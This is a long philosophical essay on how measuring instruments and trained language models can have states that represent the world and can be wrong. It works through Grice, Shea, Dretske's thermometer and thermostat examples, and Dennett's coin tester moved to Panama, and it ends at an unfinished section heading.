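# Representation by design in measuring instruments and trained language models

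## What it takes for a state to mean something

Representation by design is the idea that an artefact's states can be about the world, and right or wrong about it, because of the purpose for which someone built or trained the artefact. Measuring instruments are the traditional examples, and language models, the computer systems behind chatbots, are the newest. Philosophers now study language models using theories of meaning first developed for sentences, animals and simple machines.

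Such a theory has to explain what makes a device's output an error. A nurse takes the temperature of a patient who is at 38.5 °C, and the thermometer reads 37 °C. A student asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Both devices obeyed the laws of nature. The mercury rose only as far as the heat reaching it allowed, perhaps because the nurse took the thermometer out too soon, and the chatbot's software did its arithmetic correctly. A puddle freezing overnight obeys the same laws, but nobody thinks a puddle can freeze incorrectly. Calling the two outputs mistakes holds them to a further standard. On one view, that standard lies wholly with the people who read the outputs. On another, making a device for a job can give its states a standard of their own.

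### Natural and non-natural meaning

Most later work starts from the distinction Grice (1957) drew in *Meaning* between natural and non-natural meaning. Spots on a patient's skin mean measles in the natural sense, so if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean in the non-natural sense that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats to spare. Smoke naturally means fire, so it cannot mean fire falsely, but a sentence can be meaningful and false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out.

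Grice had four further tests. One can speak of "what was meant" by the rings, conclude that somebody, the conductor, meant it or should have, and put the meaning in quotation marks, as in "the rings mean 'the bus is full'". One can't do any of this with the spots. Their meaning can instead be paraphrased with a sentence that begins with "the fact that", such as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles". The same paraphrase applied to the bell may be true, but it would describe evidence rather than give the meaning of the signal.

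A thermometer reading has features of both natural and non-natural meaning, the two kinds Grice distinguished. The height of the mercury is an effect of heat, much as spots are an effect of infection, and in that sense a mistaken reading of 37 never meant that the patient was at 37. Yet the numeral the nurse reads is wrong. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that instruments that display information in conventional symbols at least blur Grice's distinction.

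Grice's own analysis of non-natural meaning does not help much here. On this analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce a belief in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife in a compromising scene with drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident, so Grice denied that it had non-natural meaning. The drawing would make him suspicious only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something. A thermometer reading resembles the photograph, since the nurse believes it without wondering what anyone wanted her to believe. Traffic lights were a similar problem for Grice. Red means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that the local authority meant this each time the lights changed, so he settled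 for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". It is harder still to say whose intentions these would be for the chatbot, because nobody at the company that trained it meant that Sydney is the capital.

### Information and content

Few signs have natural meaning in Grice's strict sense, since most of them fail now and then, and a good deal of recent philosophy works with a weaker relation. One state carries information about another when its occurrence changes the probability of the other. The philosopher Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the definition as an inequality. Where F is the state of one thing and G the state of another, F carries information about G if and only if

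P(G | F) ≠ P(G),

the left-hand side being the probability of G given F. Suppose that one patient in ten on a ward has a fever, and that among patients whose thermometer reads above 38 the figure is nine in ten. A high reading then moves the probability of fever from 0.1 to 0.9. The tenth patient, who has a high reading and no fever, does not cancel the relation. Reliability is a further matter: it is how often a device's state matches the condition with which it is correlated.

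Neither notion determines what a reading means. Shea points out that any state carries information about very many conditions at once. The high reading also raises the probability that the glass is warm, that the patient has an infection and that the nurse will call a doctor. Picking the strongest correlation does not help, because the mercury tracks the temperature of its own glass bulb more closely than it tracks the patient's. A reading also seems able to have meaning without carrying information. A thermometer stuck at 37 carries no information about anybody's temperature, but a nurse would still call its reading wrong for the feverish patient and right, by luck, for the healthy one.

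The nurse is then judging the reading by its representational content, which is what a state presents as being the case. The content fixes a correctness condition, which is how things have to be for the state to be correct. For the reading of 37, the condition is that the patient is at 37 °C. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. The physical or computational state that has the content is called its vehicle. In a thermometer the vehicle is the mercury column, and in a language model it is perhaps an activation pattern, one of the sets of numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that the term "vehicle" lets researchers discuss a candidate state before deciding whether it has any content. Vehicle and content can vary separately. Lit digits on a screen can have the same content as a column of mercury,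 and a column of the same height in a barometer would be about air pressure.

In Shea's account, misrepresentation is puzzling because correctness depends on facts outside the system, and these seem to make no difference to what happens inside it. The mercury in a thermometer can stand at 37 for a healthy patient and also for a feverish one whose nurse was in a hurry, but only the first reading is correct. If the reading meant whatever causes it, it would mean "the patient is at 37, or is hotter and the nurse was in a hurry", which is true of both patients, so neither reading would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses this as the disjunction problem, named after the "or". A theory of meaning has to pick out which of a state's causes counts. Many philosophers think that function does this, since the reading is there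 to show the patient's temperature and not the nurse's haste.

### Three kinds of function

"Function" has at least three relevant senses, which the thorns of a hawthorn hedge can illustrate. A selected-effects function is the past effect of a trait that explains why the trait persisted or spread. Hawthorns with thorns left more descendants because the thorns hurt the mouths of browsing animals, so the thorns' function in this sense is to deter browsers. An intention-derived function is what a thing's makers or users mean it to do. A farmer who plants the hedge to keep cattle in a field gives the thorns the function of holding back cattle. A role function is what a part contributes to a capacity of the whole, regardless of its history or purpose. The hedge shelters nesting birds, and the thorns contribute to this by keeping cats out, even if no hawthorn ever spread for that reason and the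 farmer never thought about birds.

The choice matters because error requires a standard that a thing can fail to meet. A thorn that grows soft malfunctions because it still has the selected-effects function of deterring browsers, and a hedge with a gap malfunctions because it still has the job the farmer gave it. Philosophers often define role functions by what a part is actually disposed to do. Under that definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a part cannot fail in this way. A thorn too soft to stop a cat does not have the role of stopping cats. Some defenders of role functions accept this and hold that biology can do without a notion of malfunction. Others identify malfunction with what is statistically unusual.

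Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, or on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Most defenders of these theories take a thing's function to be the effect it was selected for, and several count learning within a single lifetime, as well as evolution, as a form of selection.

### Original and derived content

For a thermometer, the obvious function to appeal to is the intention-derived one, but intentions themselves have content. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, set out the usual distinction between derived and original content. A printed sentence about Napoleon has derived content, since it is about him only because of the people who use the language and have beliefs about him. Original content is content that a state has independently of anybody's interpretation or purposes. Shea argues that at least some mental states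 must have original content, because if every state got its content from another, the explanation would regress without end. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, is among those who reject this doctrine, and denies that human minds are special in this way.

A theory of original content therefore cannot rest on functions that come from someone's intentions without being circular. Shea accepts this for deliberate design, and leaves such design out of his account of where underived content comes from. He also distinguishes two ways people give content to the things they make. They can design a system to bring about some result, and its internal states may then have content because of the part they play in the task. Or they can intend an item to stand for something, as when a programmer decides what the entries in a database represent. A mercury thermometer involves both,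 since someone designed the tube to respond to heat and someone chose the numerals on the scale.

Derived content can still be wrong. A misprinted timetable is wrong, and people miss trains because of it. The thermometer's error and the chatbot's can likewise be errors in the full sense even if all their content comes from people. Dennett and Haugeland imagined a computer that answers typed questions from an encyclopedia loaded into it. They described a view on which this system would remain a tool, with no aboutness beyond what people's use of it supplies, even if naive users felt that they were communicating with another person. They called this theme persuasive but not really an argument. A chatbot looks like a larger version of this system, except that nobody typed in its entries.

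### How developers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as layers of simple connected units, with a numerical weight on each connection. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, transforms the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Developers choose a task and a measure of performance instead of writing rules for what the model should say, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the score.

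In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". After "is", an early version of the model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.3. The training procedure scores the prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. If the document had said "Sydney", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "Sydney". Repeating this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words produces a base model, which generates text by choosing a likely next token, adding it to the sequence and predicting again. Base models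 continue text plausibly but do not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers first train it further on selected prompts paired with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning. They then have people rank alternative responses and train the model to produce the preferred kind more often, with aims that include helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A program can do the grading when it can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a test. In these later stages, a fluent answer can be rated lower because it is false.

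Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from pre-training that a language model only predicts tokens. This conclusion ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. A greater difficulty for theories of content is that training fits two descriptions. People train models on purpose, which suggests intention-derived functions and derived content. But some settings of the weights also survive training because of their effects, which looks more like selection. Much of the disagreement about whether a chatbot's states have content of their own is about which description matters more.

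### Internal states and printed sentences

Both the sentences a language model prints and the activation patterns inside it could have content. The sentences consist of public words that already had meanings before the model was trained, such as "Sydney" as the name of a city. An activation pattern has no conventional meaning of this kind, so any content it has must come from something else, such as what it carries information about, how the model uses it, or what training shaped it to do. One kind of content might therefore be present without the other. For example, the printed word "Sydney" could mean the city entirely because people use it that way, even if nothing inside the model represents the city.

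Subject-verb agreement is a small example of what researchers look for inside a language model. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If they then erase that information and the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using it. Millière and Buckner argue that showing that the model has this information and uses it still does not show that the pattern of activations can be correct or incorrect about the subject. They hold that this also requires a theory of what the pattern has the function of representing.

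Such a theory would not show that a chatbot understands anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of language models represent the world, but they add that having such states does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Shea also sets consciousness aside, noting that a person walking down a busy street adjusts each step by tracking other people's movements, and that this processing need not be conscious. In a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this point about understanding, but their theory has to answer his other charge, that meaning enters the machine only through the people who write the training text,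 set the targets and interpret the results.

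## A thermometer: indicating a temperature and representing it

Stegemann used the thermometer as an example of correlation without understanding. The American philosopher Fred Dretske used it to ask what a device needs, beyond a correlation, to be capable of being wrong. He worked on this question in three books and a series of papers between 1981 and 1995. On his account, a device represents a condition when it has the job of indicating that condition, and it misrepresents the condition when it does the job badly. People gave the thermometer its job, and Dretske thought this was enough for its readings to be false but not for it to have meanings of its own.

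### Signals that cannot be false

The first of the books, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), contains a strict definition of the information in a signal. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates it: a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows, and the probability given k alone is less than 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading rules out an empty tank. This is much stronger than carrying information in Shea's sense, for which a high reading need only change the probability of a fever. In later work Dretske also called the strict relation indication, and Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, points out that he treated the two terms as equivalent. "Indication" keeps it apart from the weaker relation.

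Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a patient has a fever and the information that she has a rash, each at 0.91, but not the information that she has both, because the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Second, if a chart matches the thermometer with a probability of 0.91, and the thermometer matches the patient with a probability of 0.91, the probability that the chart matches the patient may fall below 0.9. Dretske held that a perfect copy of a signal should lose nothing, and called this the xerox principle. Third, he thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, for example, does not know that it is red.

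It follows that nothing can indicate that a patient is at 37 °C unless the patient is at 37 °C. Dretske wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. If a state sometimes occurs without a certain condition, it never indicated that condition specifically. Rupert's example is a person who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. The state that cows produce in this person indicates only that a cow or a horse is present, which is true whenever the state occurs.

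Hardly any instrument seems to meet such a standard, since a spring can weaken and a tube can crack. Dretske replied that people hold certain conditions fixed when they work out what a signal indicates, much as they call a room empty without counting the dust. He called these the channel conditions and admitted that choosing them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, argued that a similar choice, about where an animal's habitat ends, can leave no definite answer about what a state indicates. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and then also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but lack the poison. Suppose a region has only monarchs at one end and plenty of both species at the other. Somewhere between the two ends, the state that makes a bird avoid a butterfly changes from indicating monarchs to indicating monarchs or viceroys, but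 Stich saw no principled place to draw the line.

Even where the line is clear, a reading cannot indicate a condition wrongly. The reading always occurs with its condition while the channel conditions hold, and if they fail, it does not indicate that condition at all.

### A job that a state can do badly

To account for error, Dretske distinguished a type of state from its instances. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless map-maker puts blue where there is only sand, the patch still belongs to the type used to indicate water, so the map is wrong. Dretske (1984) turned this idea into a definition in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*. A representational system is any system whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with some other object, condition or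 magnitude. Dretske remarked that this does not require much, and he counted a car's rev counter and an ordinary doorbell as representational systems.

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske called the result functional meaning, to distinguish it from Grice's natural meaning. Feser (2010) explains it with a doorbell that rings because of a fault. The ring does not naturally mean that someone pressed the button, since nobody did. People still take it to mean this because they use doorbells to find out when someone is at the door.

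Dretske's rule for finding the content of a particular state is to ask what the world would be like if the instrument were working properly. *Dretske on introspection* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) quotes his 1994 example of a pressure gauge. If a properly working gauge goes into a certain state in response to 10 pounds per square inch, that state represents the pressure as 10. A gauge that goes into the same state at 14 misrepresents the pressure.

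### A scale that slips by three millimetres

Suppose that a maker puts an unmarked mercury tube into melting ice and scratches a line where the column stops, at 20 mm, and then puts it into boiling water and scratches another line at 220 mm. The two lines are 200 mm apart and stand for 0 °C and 100 °C, so each degree takes up 2 mm. For a column of height h, the temperature is

T = (h − 20)/2.

A column at 94 mm therefore reads 37 °C. The maker engraves the degrees on a metal strip and screws it to the tube. Years later the screw works loose and the strip slides 3 mm up the tube. The mark for zero is now at 23 mm, so a column at h mm reads (h − 23)/2, which is 1.5 degrees too low at every height.

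| Patient's temperature | Height of column | Reading before the slip | Reading after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5 °C | 91 mm | 35.5 | 34 |
| 37 °C | 94 mm | 37 | 35.5 |
| 38.5 °C | 97 mm | 38.5 | 37 |

The readings carry as much information after the slip as before. If a patient is equally likely to be at any of the eight whole degrees from 35 to 42, each reading still carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because the eight temperatures produce eight different readings. The correlation is perfect even by Dretske's strict standard, because a reading of 37 makes it certain that the bulb is at 38.5 as long as the strip stays where it is. If readings meant what they indicate, 37 would now mean 38.5 and the thermometer would be working correctly.

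The nurse will say that the thermometer is wrong, and by Dretske's rule she is right, because the instrument is supposed to read 37 at 37 degrees, not at 38.5. But the rule gives this answer only when it is applied to the column's position against the marks. The column's height, 97 mm, is correct for 38.5 degrees. People assigned the function of showing degrees to the mercury's position on the scale, so that position is the vehicle.

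A perfect correlation is therefore possible even if every reading is false, or if there are no readings at all. A steel railway rail 25 metres long grows by about 0.3 mm for each degree of warming, so someone who measured it carefully could work out its temperature. Yet the rail represents nothing. If rust jams one end so that the rail stays short on a hot afternoon, the track may buckle, but the rail has not misrepresented the temperature. Now suppose a railway worker paints a scale on the ground beside the free end and checks it each morning before deciding how fast the trains may run. A jammed rail would then give a false reading. The steel expands exactly as before, so the difference must come from the job the worker has given it.

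An individual instrument can represent without being reliable. The thermometer stuck at 37 carries no information about anyone's temperature, yet its reading is false of a feverish patient because it belongs to a type of state that was assigned the job of indicating temperature. The makers presumably assigned that job because other thermometers did track temperature. But when people assign the function, even a reliable type does not seem strictly necessary. Dretske mentions tea leaves, whose arrangement does not depend on a person's future and so carries no information about it. A fortune-teller with a printed key to the shapes has still given them the job of indicating the future, and her customers can complain that the leaves were wrong.

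### Why the column is about temperature

Dretske's strict relation is no more selective than Shea's weaker one. A mercury column indicates its own height, the mercury's volume, the bulb's temperature and how far the glass has expanded.

People read a thermometer's column only to find out how hot things are, and this purpose narrows the list. The glass expands too, though much less than mercury does, so the column rises by the difference between the two expansions. The maker's lines at ice and boiling water allow for this. If the glassworks switched to a glass that expanded more, the maker would move the lines to keep the temperature readings correct, and would not care that each height now corresponded to a different expansion of the glass. Some seventeenth-century instruments had tubes open to the air, so their levels changed with air pressure as well as with heat. People who wanted to measure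 heat treated the effect of pressure as a fault, and sealing the tube removed it.

It is harder to say why the reading concerns the patient and not just the bulb. When the nurse takes a working thermometer out too soon, the column may show the bulb's temperature quite accurately. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson, 1996) summarises a natural version of this problem from Dretske's *Misrepresentation*. Certain bacteria in northern oceans have an internal magnetic sensor that lines them up with magnetic north. Swimming that way takes them down, away from surface water that contains enough oxygen to kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface. The sensor has still detected the direction of the local field correctly, so it is in error only if its function is to indicate the direction of safe water.

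Dretske answered that an organism needs more than one way of detecting the same condition. Richardson imagines a bacterium that can also sense bright light. If either the light or the magnetic field is enough to make it flee, the state that makes it flee is better described as indicating the oxygen-rich water that both go with. A critic can still say that the state indicates "bright light or this direction of the field". Dretske therefore appealed to creatures that can keep learning new signs of the same condition. He argued that the content of the state stays the same as the list of signs grows, so the content cannot be the list. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that even this appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible.

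A mercury thermometer has only one way of detecting heat and cannot learn another. By Dretske's standard for organisms, its column would therefore represent the patient's temperature no more than the temperature of its own bulb. But the column does represent the patient's temperature, because that is what its makers meant it to measure, and their purposes can determine what it represents without any change to the glass or the mercury.

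### What calibration adds

A column of mercury in an unmarked tube can show that one bath is hotter than another, and can get this wrong if the mercury sticks, but no height is right or wrong for 37 °C. Calibration gives each height a number, so a reading can be right or wrong about a specific temperature, though the mercury follows heat no more closely than before. Calibration also relies on assumptions. The maker in the example checked only two heights and divided the space between them evenly, assuming the bore was uniform. A narrow stretch halfway up would make the readings near 50 °C wrong while leaving those at 0 and 100 °C correct. If the maker had instead copied the marks from a faulty thermometer, the new scale would have had the same fault from the start.

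Eran Tal, a philosopher of science who studies measurement, distinguishes an instrument's indication from a measurement outcome. His "indication" is the instrument's final state, such as the column's position opposite the mark for 37, not the relation Dretske uses the word for. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object measured, for example that the patient's temperature is 37 °C, give or take a tenth of a degree. People infer the outcome from the indication using a model of how the instrument behaves, and they build and test that model by calibration.

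A nurse who knows that the strip has slipped can read 37, add 1.5 and write 38.5 on the chart. Her entry is correct although the thermometer's reading was wrong. Now suppose the hospital never repairs the strip, but tapes a card to the case with the instruction to add 1.5. After a few years, a reading of 37 is no longer obviously an error for a patient at 38.5, because the numeral has become something like a code for 38.5 to the people who use this thermometer. Whether the reading is right depends on the rule they use to convert marks to degrees, and measuring the mercury will not reveal that rule.

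### Which object the reading is about

Unlike a reading, an outcome also names the object measured. In the passage that Byrne and Paul quote, Dretske points out that the same thermometer can show how hot your coffee is, how warm your living room is or whether you have a fever. Its task is to provide information about temperature, not to identify what has that temperature. The content of a reading is only that *this*, whatever the thermometer is in, is at 37 °C. To find out whose temperature it is, someone has to see where the thermometer is. If a nurse writes one patient's temperature on another's chart, the outcome she records is false, even though the thermometer's reading was correct.

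The reading is still about one particular object. Dretske's room thermometer reads 72 °F because his room is at 72 °F, and it would have read something else if his room had been warmer. His neighbour's room may also be at 72 °F, but the reading does not depend on it. Photographs are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Dennis Stampe, an early defender of causal theories of content, in which a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The 1984 paper had already distinguished what an instrument represents, which Dretske called the topic, from how the instrument represents it, which he called the comment. Location and causation determine the topic of a thermometer reading, and the scale determines the comment.

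Byrne and Paul were not convinced that this holds for every representational device. They accused Dretske of wrongly inferring that a thermometer does not represent its own location from the claim that it does not represent the living room *as a living room*. They also mentioned a Nest, a household thermostat whose display gives the temperature as 66 degrees downstairs. Dretske could reply that the owner typed in "downstairs" and that the display would still show it if someone carried the device up to the attic. But the display would then give the wrong location, so a device can represent its location if people give it that function. The claim about location is best taken as true of ordinary thermometers, whose makers did not give them that function.

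### The thermostat and its furnace

Some older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room cools. When it bends far enough, it closes a switch that lights the furnace. According to Stich, Dretske held that the strip only indicates the temperature until someone builds it into the thermostat, and that it then represents the temperature as well. The strip turns on the heating by itself, whereas the column in a thermometer affects the world mainly through the people who read it.

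Dretske cared about this because he wanted to explain how the content of a belief can affect what someone does. A representation can have effects that don't depend on its content. In the 1984 paper, he imagined using a picture of a black horse to cover a hole in the wall, where a picture of a white cow would have done just as well. Rupert's example is an opera singer whose voice shatters a glass and would have done so whatever her words meant. So it isn't enough for a state to indicate something and also cause something; it has to get its causal role because of what it indicates.

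The strip seems to fail this test, since the switch closes because of the strip's shape and not because of anything it indicates. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske replied by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off an event, as the chill in the room sets off the furnace tonight. A structuring cause explains why a thing is wired so that one event leads to another. The engineer connected this strip to the furnace because its bending indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain why the furnace lights when the room is cold.

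The thermostat is still a worrying example for the theory, because other machine parts seem to pass the same test. *Representation Re-construed* describes an objection of this kind to *Explaining Behavior* from the philosopher William Ramsey. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason, yet it seems absurd to say that the pin represents the trigger. Dretske could answer that the pin's function is to strike the cartridge, not to indicate anything, but one could equally say that the function of the thermostat's strip is to close a switch. An ordinary thermometer avoids this difficulty because its only purpose is to let people find out the temperature. The thermostat makes more use of its state than the thermometer does, but it is more doubtful that the thermostat represents anything.

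*Representation Re-construed* excludes the firing pin in a different way. It proposes that scientists attribute representations to parts of a system only when they see the system as something like an organism, with goals and with mechanisms that produce behaviour to serve them. People easily see a frog this way but hardly ever see a gun this way. A robot named Herbert, which wandered around a laboratory collecting drink cans, falls somewhere between. A thermostat could also be a borderline case, since people can think of it as trying to keep a house warm. The proposal fits how people talk, but it mostly explains when they are willing to attribute representations, so it is a poor basis for showing that the strip represents the temperature regardless of how anyone sees it.

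### Why machines have no meanings of their own

Dretske did not think that thermostats have meanings independently of people. What the strip indicates affected the wiring only because an engineer knew about it. If the engineer had connected the strip to a dehumidifier in the mistaken belief that it responded to damp, the strip would have acquired the job of indicating damp, which it could not do. The engineer's beliefs would still explain the wiring, even though they were false.

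He argued that learning can take the engineer's place. Stich illustrates this with a rat in a box where pressing a bar delivers food only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but at first it does not affect whether the rat presses the bar. As the rat is rewarded, that state comes to cause the pressing, and it does so because it indicates that the light is on. Learning made this connection, not the experimenter who designed the box, so the state acquires a function, and with it a content, that does not depend on how anyone interprets the rat.

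This independence makes the function less precise. The rat's state indicates that the light is on, that a switch has closed and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich could not see how to tell which of these it has the function of indicating. He had the same difficulty with a dog that hides when it hears its master fumbling with the lock, which he does only when he is drunk and violent. The state that sends the dog to the basement might have the function of indicating the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating. Richardson replies that a more careful analysis of functions solves the puzzle. The puzzle hardly arises for the thermostat, because the engineer can say what the strip is for. An artefact's functions depend on the thoughts of the people who assign them, so they can be as definite as those thoughts but cannot explain where thoughts get their content.

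Dretske (2000), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, compares understanding a thing to having a recipe for it. A recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient, and for the same reason a recipe for thought cannot include "interpretive attitudes or explanatory stances", even those of other people (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's course notes, *Robot Intentionality III*). This rules out a thermometer's assigned function as an ingredient, but not its correlation with temperature. According to the same notes, Dretske thought that ingredients with some aboutness of their own, such as compasses, could be found at the local hardware store. A compass needle would depend on the earth's field whether or not anyone knew about it. On this view, a thermometer's indicating does not depend on people, but its function does, and therefore so does its ability to be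 wrong.

Dretske later classified representational systems along the same lines. Scaruffi, in *The Nature of Consciousness*, lists three types. Maps and codes have no natural connection with what they represent, so people supply both the connection and the function. Gauges respond to the conditions they represent, but people supply their function. Natural systems also respond to conditions, but nobody assigned their functions. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske extended his account of natural systems to mental states in general. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* explains that, on this view, if an animal's state is supposed to indicate that it is dark, the state's content is that it is dark.

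Dretske's earlier account of computers would place them with the maps and codes. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argued that computers do not even do arithmetic, because they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. He held that for the symbols to be information in the true sense, they would have to matter to the thing that manipulates them. This requires more than having a function to indicate. It also goes further than the case of the engineer, which supports only the claim that assigned functions do not give a machine meanings of its own. A machine whose internal states got their causal roles from training, without anyone knowing what they indicated, would be harder to classify.

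### Whether function is just interpretation

A sceptic can object that a thermometer's function is nothing more than the way people interpret it. On this view, saying that the column has the function of indicating temperature just means that people read temperatures off it. According to the Texas course notes, the philosopher John Searle took a similar view of computers, arguing that observers read computation into physical processes and give them at most a derived aboutness. The tea-leaf example supports the objection, since the leaves' function consists entirely of the fortune-teller's use of her key to interpret them.

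Dretske's defenders can reply that a function limits what the readers of an instrument may correctly take it to mean. If a visiting nurse used to Fahrenheit reads 37 on a Celsius thermometer and thinks the patient is close to freezing, she has misread it, and her interpretation does not change what the thermometer represents. Likewise, the thermometer with the slipped scale is inaccurate even if everyone on the ward trusts it. An assigned function also helps explain how an instrument is built. The thermometer has a thin bore because its makers wanted small changes in temperature to produce visible movements, and a sealed end because they did not want it to respond to air pressure. Measuring temperature explains nothing about how the rail was built, although anyone can interpret its length as a reading.

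These replies show that the content of a reading can differ from what one reader, or even every current reader, takes it to be, but not that it is independent of people. The correction card changed what the mark for 37 stood for without altering the tube, and a climber who puts a thermometer in boiling water to work out the altitude gives the instrument another job in the same way. Dretske accepted that the content of instrument readings depends on people in this way. If content that comes from people is real content, this dependence is no reason to deny that the readings can be false.

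## A coin tester moved to Panama: whose purposes decide

Dennett used the coin tester in a drinks machine to ask what happens when people change a device's job without changing the device. In the autumn of 1985 he proposed the tester to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and some others as a very simple case of misrepresentation, since these testers sometimes accept worthless discs. Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived content. Dennett came to see this reply as the root of his disagreements with Fodor, Dretske, John Searle and several other philosophers.

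### From the United States to Panama

An American company makes the tester to accept US quarters. Dennett calls it a two-bitser, after an old slang term for 25 cents. When a customer inserts a quarter, the tester normally goes into a state called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. If Q has a content, it is roughly that a genuine US quarter is here now. But the tester responds only to physical features such as weight, thickness and diameter, so a metal disc similar enough in these respects also puts it into Q. The tester also occasionally rejects a genuine quarter.

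Engineers could build a tester that rejects such discs, known as slugs. Forgers might then make better slugs, and as long as slugs are rare it is cheaper to tolerate a few. Nothing in the mechanism makes accepting a slug a mistake, and one could describe the device as a quarter-or-slug detector that hardly ever goes wrong. Dennett holds that the tester is a quarter detector only because the people who design, build, own and use it share the intention that it detect quarters.

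Suppose someone installs the tester in Panama, where the coin of the same value is the quarter-balboa. A coin dealer told Dennett that American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. A person can tell the two coins apart by their designs, but a standard drinks machine cannot. The tester therefore goes into the same physical state for the same objects in Panama as it did in the United States. Accepting a quarter-balboa used to be a mistake but is now correct, and a US quarter now counts as a slug.

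This assumes that the owner wants only quarter-balboas. Panama uses US money alongside its own coins, and an owner there might be happy to accept either. The tester's job would then be to detect quarters or quarter-balboas, and only other objects could trigger it by mistake. An "or" in the content is not a problem when people want the device to detect either thing.

The first day in Panama is harder to judge. If the tester has already worked in the United States for ten years and nobody has reset its counter, does it correctly detect the first quarter-balboa, or does it mistake the coin for a quarter? Examining the mechanism will not help, because a tester built for the Panamanian government could work in exactly the same way.

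Dennett answers that what the tester's acceptances mean depends on how it got to Panama. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise there chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct, whatever the counter reads. If it arrived by mistake or coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing. If somebody then notices that it is useful and puts it to work, its acceptances from then on mean that a quarter-balboa is present.

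His verdict on the accident is odd. If a shipping company sends a machine to Panama City instead of Miami, and a docker plugs it in and buys a drink with a quarter-balboa, the American owner loses a drink and gets a coin that shops in Miami will refuse. The tester seems to have made a mistake it was always liable to make. It is hard to see why its old function should end before anyone has given it a new one.

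### The argument from derived content

Dennett expected his opponents to accept most of this, since for them it only confirms that machines have no content of their own. They argue that the move to Panama changed what the accepting state means without changing anything inside the tester, so the meaning must depend on the purposes of the people around it. In their view, a state whose meaning depends entirely on other people's purposes means nothing by itself, and its errors are errors only relative to those people.

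Searle supports the argument with a general distinction, explained in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, between intrinsic features of the world, such as the mass of an electron, and features that exist only relative to observers, such as functions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, he similarly holds that words have derived intentionality, or aboutness, which rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind. Dennett also quotes Saul Kripke, who wrote that whether a machine malfunctions is "not a property of the machine itself as a physical object" and depends on what its designer specified.

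Dretske's complaint that a computer's symbols do not matter to the computer also applies to the tester, because it released drinks in Panama exactly as it had at home.

All these philosophers think that people are different from the coin tester. Dennett imagines a man named Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then takes Jones to a planet with no horses but with schmorses, which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, he might wrongly believe it is a horse or rightly believe it is a schmorse. Anyone who feels sure there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody could discover it, believes in original content. Dennett does not feel sure of this, and thinks Jones should be treated like the coin tester.

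### A robot to guard a sleeper

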